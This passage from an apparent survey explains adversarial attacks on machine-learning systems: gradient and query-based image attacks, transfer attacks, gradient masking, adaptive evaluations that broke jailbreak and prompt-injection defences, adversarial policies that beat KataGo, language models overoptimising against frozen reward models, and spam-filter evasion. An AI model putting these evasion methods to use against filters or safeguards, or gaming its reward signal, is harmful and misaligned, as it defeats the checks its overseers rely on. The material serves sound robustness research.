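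Over short distances, a neural network often behaves almost linearly. With the same limit, the one-step method made one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) found that, for small changes, the accuracy lost was roughly proportional to ε in every model they tried, including linear classifiers, large ImageNet networks and a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. They explain that a network gives each class a score, and for many inputs the top two scores are almost equal. Doubling the change therefore overturns about twice as many answers, and there is no size below which an attack stops working. At an ε of 0.2 of one brightness step, the ImageNet networks had already lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary image file cannot store so small a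 change, so this attack would need direct access to the numbers that enter the network.

With larger changes, the gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide, because it alters as the input moves. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method was built for speed, and that several smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent, the usual form of this idea, repeats:

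*xᵗ*⁺¹ = Π(*xᵗ* + α × sign(gradient of the loss at *xᵗ*))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The search usually starts from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can run it many times and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. These extra steps would not help against the fraud screen, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere.

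Some searches change only a small part of the input. Papernot and McDaniel's group calculated how each output of a digit classifier depends on each pixel, then altered only the pixels that did most to raise the score of a chosen wrong digit. The classifier gave that digit in 97.1% of attempts, with 4% of the pixels changed on average, and each attempt took less than a second. A fraudster who can alter only some features of a payment would need this kind of search.

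### Estimating the direction from answers

An attacker who can only submit inputs cannot calculate the gradient but can estimate it. If the model returns its probabilities, the attacker adds a small random pattern to the image, notes the probability of the desired wrong label, subtracts the same pattern, and notes the probability again. The difference between the two answers measures how much that pattern helps. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its difference, gives an estimate of the gradient:

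estimate = (1 / 2*n*σ) × sum of [P(*x* + σ*uᵢ*) − P(*x* − σ*uᵢ*)] × *uᵢ*

Each *uᵢ* is a random pattern, σ sets its strength, and *n* is the number of patterns. The attacker then uses the estimate in projected gradient descent.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many queries this takes on an ImageNet classifier. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random as the target and let each pixel value change by up to 5% of its range.

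| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns only its top label, the label the attacker wants doesn't appear at first, so the attack starts from a real picture of the desired class and gradually moves it towards the original picture while keeping that label. If the model gives no probabilities, the attack makes many noisy copies of the image and counts how many keep the desired label. This count is a rough substitute for a probability, but each estimate needs many more queries. One image-labelling service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with labels only.

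An attacker who will accept any wrong label needs far fewer queries and may not need a gradient. *Square Attack* (2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square by the maximum amount, keeps the change if it lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, then tries another square. With the same 5% limit, this made a ResNet-50 misclassify every image it had previously classified correctly, using 73 queries on average and a median of 11. On another network the median was a single query, because the striped pattern that starts the search was usually enough. Squares work well because a convolutional network processes images in small patches, and a square completely fills more of these patches than other shapes of the same area. When the search altered the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average rose to 339 queries.

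Many systems return only a decision, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this is enough for an attacker to find errors. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model classifies differently from the original picture. It takes a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original, then a smaller step towards it. If the model's answer is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it discards it and tries another step. The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers while getting closer to the original. On a ResNet-50, the final images were about as close to the originals as those from three methods that used the gradient, closer than two of them and slightly farther than the third.

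The weakness of the Boundary Attack is that it discards many steps. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the steps that fail. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between an input the model gets right and one it gets wrong. From there it tries many tiny random steps and records +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. It multiplies each step by its +1 or −1 and averages the results to get a direction that points roughly straight into the region of errors. The attack moves in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats. The table gives the median distance from the original for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures.

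| Queries per picture | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJumpAttack, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJumpAttack, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

Spread evenly over the picture, a distance of 9.8 changes each value by about six brightness steps out of 255, and a distance of 0.8 by about half a step. So a thousand yes-or-no answers were enough for a faint alteration in 2019, but forcing a particular wrong label still took many queries. Later methods need fewer. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions at the same distance instead of locating the boundary exactly. If only one of them produces an error, that direction is better.

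Chen and his co-authors note that a defender can make all these searches harder by limiting queries or watching for thousands of nearly identical images. An attacker avoids both obstacles by first finding the error on another model.

### Attacking a substitute

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker without training data can build a substitute for the target model. The attacker makes up inputs, submits them to the target, and trains a new model on the target's outputs. The attacker then adds inputs in the directions in which the substitute's outputs change fastest, to learn where the target's decision boundaries are. Because the attacker has full access to the finished substitute, they can use its gradient to craft an adversarial input and submit only that input to the target. Brendel's group remarked in 2017 that this worked well for handwritten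 digits, which vary little, but that nobody had yet shown it for more varied photographs. Attackers can also skip the training queries and use a public model trained on similar data as the substitute.

Whether the attack transfers depends on how well the two models' gradients agree, as *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains. Suppose a second bank's fraud screen gives the same four facts the weights 1, −2, −1 and −3 and adds a constant of 1.6. It scores the original payment at 0.4 and flags it. The fraudster knows only the first screen and submits the payment altered to defeat it. Three of the four weights have the same sign on both screens, so three of the changes lower the second screen's score and one raises it. The score falls by 0.5, to −0.1, and the payment gets through. A change calculated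 for the second screen would have lowered its score by 0.7.

Attacks can lose much more strength when transferred between real networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images and measured its accuracy under seven-step attacks from different sources. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradient, to 64.2% when it used the gradient of an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when it used the gradient of a network with the same design trained on ordinary images. A substitute with the right design was therefore almost useless if it had been trained differently.

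One remedy is to attack several substitutes at once, which makes the change more likely to exploit a cue that the target shares. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applies this to commercial models that answer questions about images. It alters a picture until several public image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, represent it much like a different picture the attacker chose, in the hope that the commercial model will do the same. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that its main technique brought an improvement with three versions of CLIP but no such gain with only one.

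Measured success against closed models varies and can be modest. *JECA^2* (2026) attacked models that judge whether a picture is fake and explain why. Images made to fool one such model, SIDA, also fooled another, FakeShield, 38.5% of the time. Using several substitute models to make the images raised this to 45.2%, but those models apparently included FakeShield itself, so the improvement is little evidence of success against unknown targets. Against general-purpose commercial models, the attack succeeded 11.9% to 18.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise. *JECA^2* does not claim that this is a strong practical attack.

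### Unaltered photographs and unusual poses

All these searches start from one input and alter it. An attacker who can choose the input can instead collect ordinary inputs and keep those the model gets wrong, as in the test set attack on the fraud screen. This is the most direct way to exploit real exceptions, such as the cow on a beach.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from public websites, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and checked the rest by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs. This selection ensured that the ResNet-50 would do badly, but a DenseNet-121 that was not used in the selection also got only about 2% right. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. An attacker could therefore have used the ResNet-50 to find photographs that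 the DenseNet-121 would misclassify.

Newer models do far better on the same photographs. CLIP scored 77% in 2021 without any training on ImageNet's labels, and CoCa, a Google model, scored 90% in 2022. Part of the gain may come from training on web collections that included some of these public photographs. More importantly, the set contains the errors of a ResNet-50, and a stronger model makes different ones. To attack CoCa, someone would have to filter a new collection with CoCa or a similar model. SpuriVerse is a newer collection built this way from GPT-4o's errors, and o3 did badly on it. A high score on an old filtered set therefore shows that a model no longer makes the errors of earlier models, but a new search can still find other errors.

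Attackers can also generate natural inputs instead of waiting for them. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a graphics program to draw three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as vehicles, at any position and angle they chose. They therefore had to vary only a handful of numbers in their search, instead of more than a hundred thousand pixel values, and every image still showed the same object. An Inception-v3 classifier easily recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all poses.

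That percentage gives every pose equal weight. Most photographs of buses show them upright and from the side, so misclassifying a bus seen from below or lying on its roof adds little to the test error, but a car's vision system may encounter one after an accident. A ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that the first network got wrong. Some of this agreement is expected, since a network that fails on most poses will fail on most of any selection of them. A detector trained on a different dataset failed on 75.5% of the same poses.

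Models have since improved on ObjectNet, the set of photographs of objects in unusual positions. CoCa scored 82.7% in 2022, compared with about 26% for the ResNets that D'Amour and his colleagues had tested two years earlier. Broader training evidently covers many more poses. But ObjectNet is a fixed set of photographs, so its scores don't measure how a model handles its worst poses, which are what Alcorn's search looks for.

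### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no error within the limit may have been too weak to find one that exists. A tester can measure robust accuracy only by running particular attacks and counting the images the model still classifies correctly, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every change the attacker may make.

Mądry and his co-authors' CIFAR-10 results show how the bound changes. Every attacked row uses the same network and the same limit of 8 brightness steps.

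| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| Seven steps | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps | 45.8% |

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a test in which projected gradient descent was run on several images from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

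That conjecture depends on the gradient being informative. If the bank altered its fraud screen to output only 0 or 1, the output would stay constant under almost every small change to the input, so its gradient would be zero and projected gradient descent would not move. The payment in the worked example would still get through, because the alteration stops one kind of search without removing any errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

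Several early defences worked largely in this way, some unintentionally. Brendel's group lists examples of what they relied on, including steps with no usable gradient, functions that flatten out, and random elements that spoil gradient estimates made from scores. One well-known defence, defensive distillation, trains a network to imitate another network's probabilities, which leaves its gradients close to zero. The Boundary Attack broke this defence because the attack uses only the network's decisions. Training on one-step attacks can have a similar effect to distillation. Mądry and his co-authors found that, for large changes, networks trained this way had no robustness against projected gradient descent, because they had adapted to the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces.

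One sign of masking is that attacks using the model's internals do worse than attacks that don't. This should never happen, because an attacker who has the model can do everything that an attacker without it can. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks where it did, again after training on one-step attacks. Taking a random step before the gradient step was enough to get around the masking. Another sign is impossibly high accuracy. Mądry and his co-authors cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, so the attack must have missed errors that were certain to exist.

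Even careful evaluators can miss masking. Mądry's group trained a handwritten-digit network to withstand a limited change to each pixel. They also tested it against changes limited by total distance, and reported good accuracy up to a distance of 4.5. *Square Attack* later ran its random search on the same kind of network at much shorter distances.

| Distance allowed | Gradient search, one start | Gradient search, 100 starts | Random squares |
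|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The figures are the accuracy that remained after each attack. The random search used only the network's scores and up to 10,000 queries per image, yet it showed that the network had seemed robust to this kind of change almost entirely because the earlier search had missed its errors. The original result held up well under the limit that the network had been trained for. The best attack in 2017 left 89.3% accuracy, and stronger attacks had lowered this only to about 88.1% by the time of *Square Attack*.

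Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. When a defence contained a step with no gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the attack's direction, then tested the result on the real defence. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many runs. This is adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies a defence and designs an attack for it. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes the random squares, later made it possible to run a reasonably strong test without this work, although a fixed set cannot cover every new defence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports that AutoAttack considerably lowered the scores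 of many models that had seemed reliable.

The same problem has reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mainly used attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested.

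Durgule looked for a way to judge a network's robustness from the course of an attack, not just its result. He recorded every step of 20-step attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Some networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves and similarly steady gradients, so a smooth attack is not evidence that it has found the worst case. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better. Durgule tested only one small network design on one simple dataset, and he recommends using such measurements only alongside a strong attack.

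## Training an opponent against a fixed model: Go programs and reward models

A gradient or query search alters a single input until the model gets it wrong. A game is harder to attack this way, because the attacker needs a series of moves and the target's replies change what is possible after each one. The attacker can instead train a second model, called an adversary, to do the searching. They freeze the target so it stops learning, let the adversary play against it many times, and reward the adversary only for winning. As training continues, the adversary more often plays the moves that lead to the target's mistakes. It may eventually learn a reliable way to get from an ordinary opening to a position in the target's error set.

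Early experiments of this kind beat simulated robots that were worse than people at their tasks, so the robots might have lost just because they lacked skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

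KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program searches through possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. It learns by self-play, in which it plays against itself and trains the network to predict the moves its search rated best and the winner of each game. Without search, the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

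### How the adversary learned

The researchers could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its outputs, but they did not use its weights, so they could not calculate its gradients. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and started from random weights. The adversary trained only on positions where it had the next move, because training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

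The adversary also needed a different kind of search. In self-play, a program's search can predict the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own, but this method is inaccurate when the opponent is a different program. At each of KataGo's turns, the adversary's search therefore took a move from KataGo's own network. This predicts KataGo well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Running KataGo's full search at each of those turns is more accurate, but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

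A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little about how to win. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo, whose developers publish its whole training history. When the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version. For the stronger of their two attacks, they then raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

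Anyone with enough computing power could train a better Go program than KataGo, but we would learn little about KataGo's errors from it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, since such an adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

### The pass attack

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It took one corner of the board and left a few scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Two human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting, but these matches were scored automatically, and a stray enemy stone could stop the area around it from counting. KataGo passed while the stray stones were still on the board. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and won with the points from its corner.

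Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo follow human custom, and KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any other set. The network also receives the rules as input, so it had the information it needed to keep playing.

Training this adversary took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A little search made KataGo much harder to beat. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual search and 88% with the version that fully simulates KataGo's search.

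The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch was also a general rule with an exception, a position called a seki, in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program could not pass, so it moved and lost stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched program, although it lost to the original.

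### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary found a different weakness. It builds a small, secure group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. A human player would see the danger and defend the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

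| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | No | 72% | 50 |

The adversary also beat the unpatched program, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch. Only 50 games were played against KataGo at ten million visits, so the adversary's true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 84%. Even the top of that range is well below 97.3%, so more search gives KataGo some protection. But it is hardly a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary gained nothing from using more than 600 visits of its own, which suggests that it relies more on a learned pattern than on looking ahead.

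This attack took 2,223 processor days of training, about 14% of KataGo's own total, but it is easy to reuse. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving a bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits as well, and other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

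The adversary plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, and so did novices who played it on the public server. KataGo's strength against good players therefore did not predict how it would do against this weak one.

Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still modelled them as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. Pelrine, who could adapt to his opponent, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary's low win rates therefore understated how much of the flaw the programs shared.

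### What self-play left out

A program that plays millions of games against itself is also training on a finite sample. The distribution *p* of that sample covers the positions that arise when both players choose moves in the same way. Some idealised forms of self-play lead, in theory, to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo learned little about positions that its own play did not produce.

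David Wu, who created KataGo, explains in the online discussion of *Go has been un-solved* why the program misjudges groups that form a ring. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a large group, such a network can pass running totals from stone to stone. For example, if a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one more liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. The network then greatly overestimates how safe the ring is.

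Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A simple count that fails only on these rings is right in more than 99.9% of games, so training is unlikely to replace it with a more complex one. Small rings cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

He is over 70% confident in the general idea, and some direct evidence supports it. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring without changing the rest of the fight corrected the evaluation. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently.

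Liberties work the same way for a ring as for any other group, so the game contains no exception here. The error came from fitting, which produced a shortcut that the sample almost never contradicted. The strict committee's records had the same defect, since a rule based on total marks fitted every student in them.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

The cyclic attack is simple enough to explain to beginners. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to get a superhuman Go program to avoid it, and trained new adversaries against each.

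KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor days, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks.

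The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained until it could beat the improved KataGo or used up its computing budget. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play.

For the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

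| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
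| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all nine adversaries it had faced, including the original. But the adversary trained against this final version won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much computing power as the defence. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much as the defence. It started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it discovered a form of that attack on its own. It was much less effective against deep search, with its win rate falling from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

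The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the small group inside them. A human player can defend against all these forms in much the same way, but learning to handle one form did not reliably help the networks with the next. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that the possible fights around a ring are too numerous to cover one by one, and that an adversary gains nothing by looking for a second weakness once the first one works. A defender who trains on whatever the adversary finds will therefore fix only a few errors at a time.

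The transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. It is consistent with the part that depends on scarce data, because the transformer also learned from its own games, where large rings were presumably just as rare. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

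The gift attack exploits a real exception to what KataGo learned in self-play. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives up two stones for a one-stone recapture that the superko rule forbids, because it would recreate an earlier board position. Wu notes that superko almost never affects the right move, and that the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. When he changed the superko setting in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. It had learned to ignore superko, which is correct in nearly every position that self-play produces.

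The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks, especially against deep search. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness, so that the target is no longer fixed.

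KataGo has continued to improve, and its training site announced a larger series of networks in May 2024 and a major software release in April 2025. The announcements cover playing strength and research features but include no win rates against newly trained adversaries. Greater strength alone is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because the networks that Tseng and colleagues beat were also stronger than the one Wang and colleagues had attacked.

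### Learned opponents outside Go

Programs trained to cooperate can have similar blind spots, but testing them requires a different reward. An adversary that shares a task with the target can make it fail by refusing to do its own part, without exposing any flaw in the target. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a training method that avoids this self-sabotage. In a game where two players collect coins, the target earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversary trained this way. The target had learned to expect players to always move around each other clockwise, which never failed in self-play because both players did so.

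An adversary may fail to beat a program only because it was trained badly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 adversaries, all trained by the same method but with different settings. For each defence, the researchers identified the most damaging 5%, or about 22 adversaries. The groups for different defences overlapped very little, so a tester has to tune the adversary separately for each program.

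### Reward models as fixed targets

The same thing can happen without anyone intending an attack. Developers often train language models on human preferences in two stages. First, people choose the better answer from each of a set of pairs, and a reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to write answers that score higher, which puts the language model in the adversary's position. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model will learn to produce that kind more often, because training rewards only the score.

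Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

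They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original with a quantity called the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed these curves:

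best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The score starts at 0. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower the score later. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the answers that the proxy scores highest would be worse than unselected ones. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score can't detect the decline.

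Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it with *n* up to 60,000. Generating sixty times as many answers raises *d*, the distance from the original model, only from 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-*n* is a slow way to reach the reward model's worst errors. Reinforcement learning can move the model much farther.

### What more comparisons change

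The overrated answers come partly from the reward model's finite sample. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the two scores. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement. Larger reward models also had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

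Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the scores separate. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a high score selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. On this account, true quality would always rise, but more slowly than the score, so such noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls.

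Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the sample. Suppose that, among the compared answers, the longer one was always better. A reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. Training then produces longer and longer answers, until they reach lengths that no comparison covered and extra words make them worse. Gao and colleagues had seen very long answers become a problem in other experiments. The reward model's rule is accurate on its sample, but optimisation moves the language model towards answers where the rule is wrong, much as the adversary steered KataGo towards rings.

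Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. This would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise.

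Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

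All this left open how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in quality cannot exceed:

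σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The second term in the minimum comes from the sample size. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The language model can therefore do no better than pick the highest of 2*pM* random draws, and that maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2*pM*. If *p* is 1%, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5σ and a million allow at most 4.5σ. A second million would add only about 0.15σ.

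The independence assumption is as extreme as Feldman's assumption that a learner can only guess about a subpopulation it has not seen. Real reward models learn about new answers from similar ones. The formula also describes the best possible use of the comparisons, so its gain levels off when *K* is too large, whereas Gao's measured scores fell.

Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted growth on real models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used the proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √*M* and 57.1% for growth in proportion to *M*.

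The exact form is less certain than it appears from these figures. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the predicted form for the smallest proxy, though the test favoured the predicted form for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The experiment gives firmer evidence that returns diminish very quickly. The researchers also used the gold model to find when to stop optimising, which a developer without one cannot do.

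As a rough guide, their formula implies that such a developer should let the allowed divergence *K* grow in line with log(*pM*), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising *K* by about 2.3. In best-of-*n* sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers. The formula gives no safe starting value for *K*, because *p* is a simplification that nobody can measure directly. Combining several reward models also reduces their exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, according to a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others that Aouad and colleagues cite.

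## Exploitation of deployed decision systems

KataGo's adversary could practise against a copy of the program for millions of moves and was not penalised for playing strangely. People who attack a spam filter or an insurer's payment system usually face tighter limits, and the message or claim that gets through must still serve its purpose.

### Innocuous words in spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many ordinary words a spammer must add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both are linear classifiers, which block a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter fits all the weights together.

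Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

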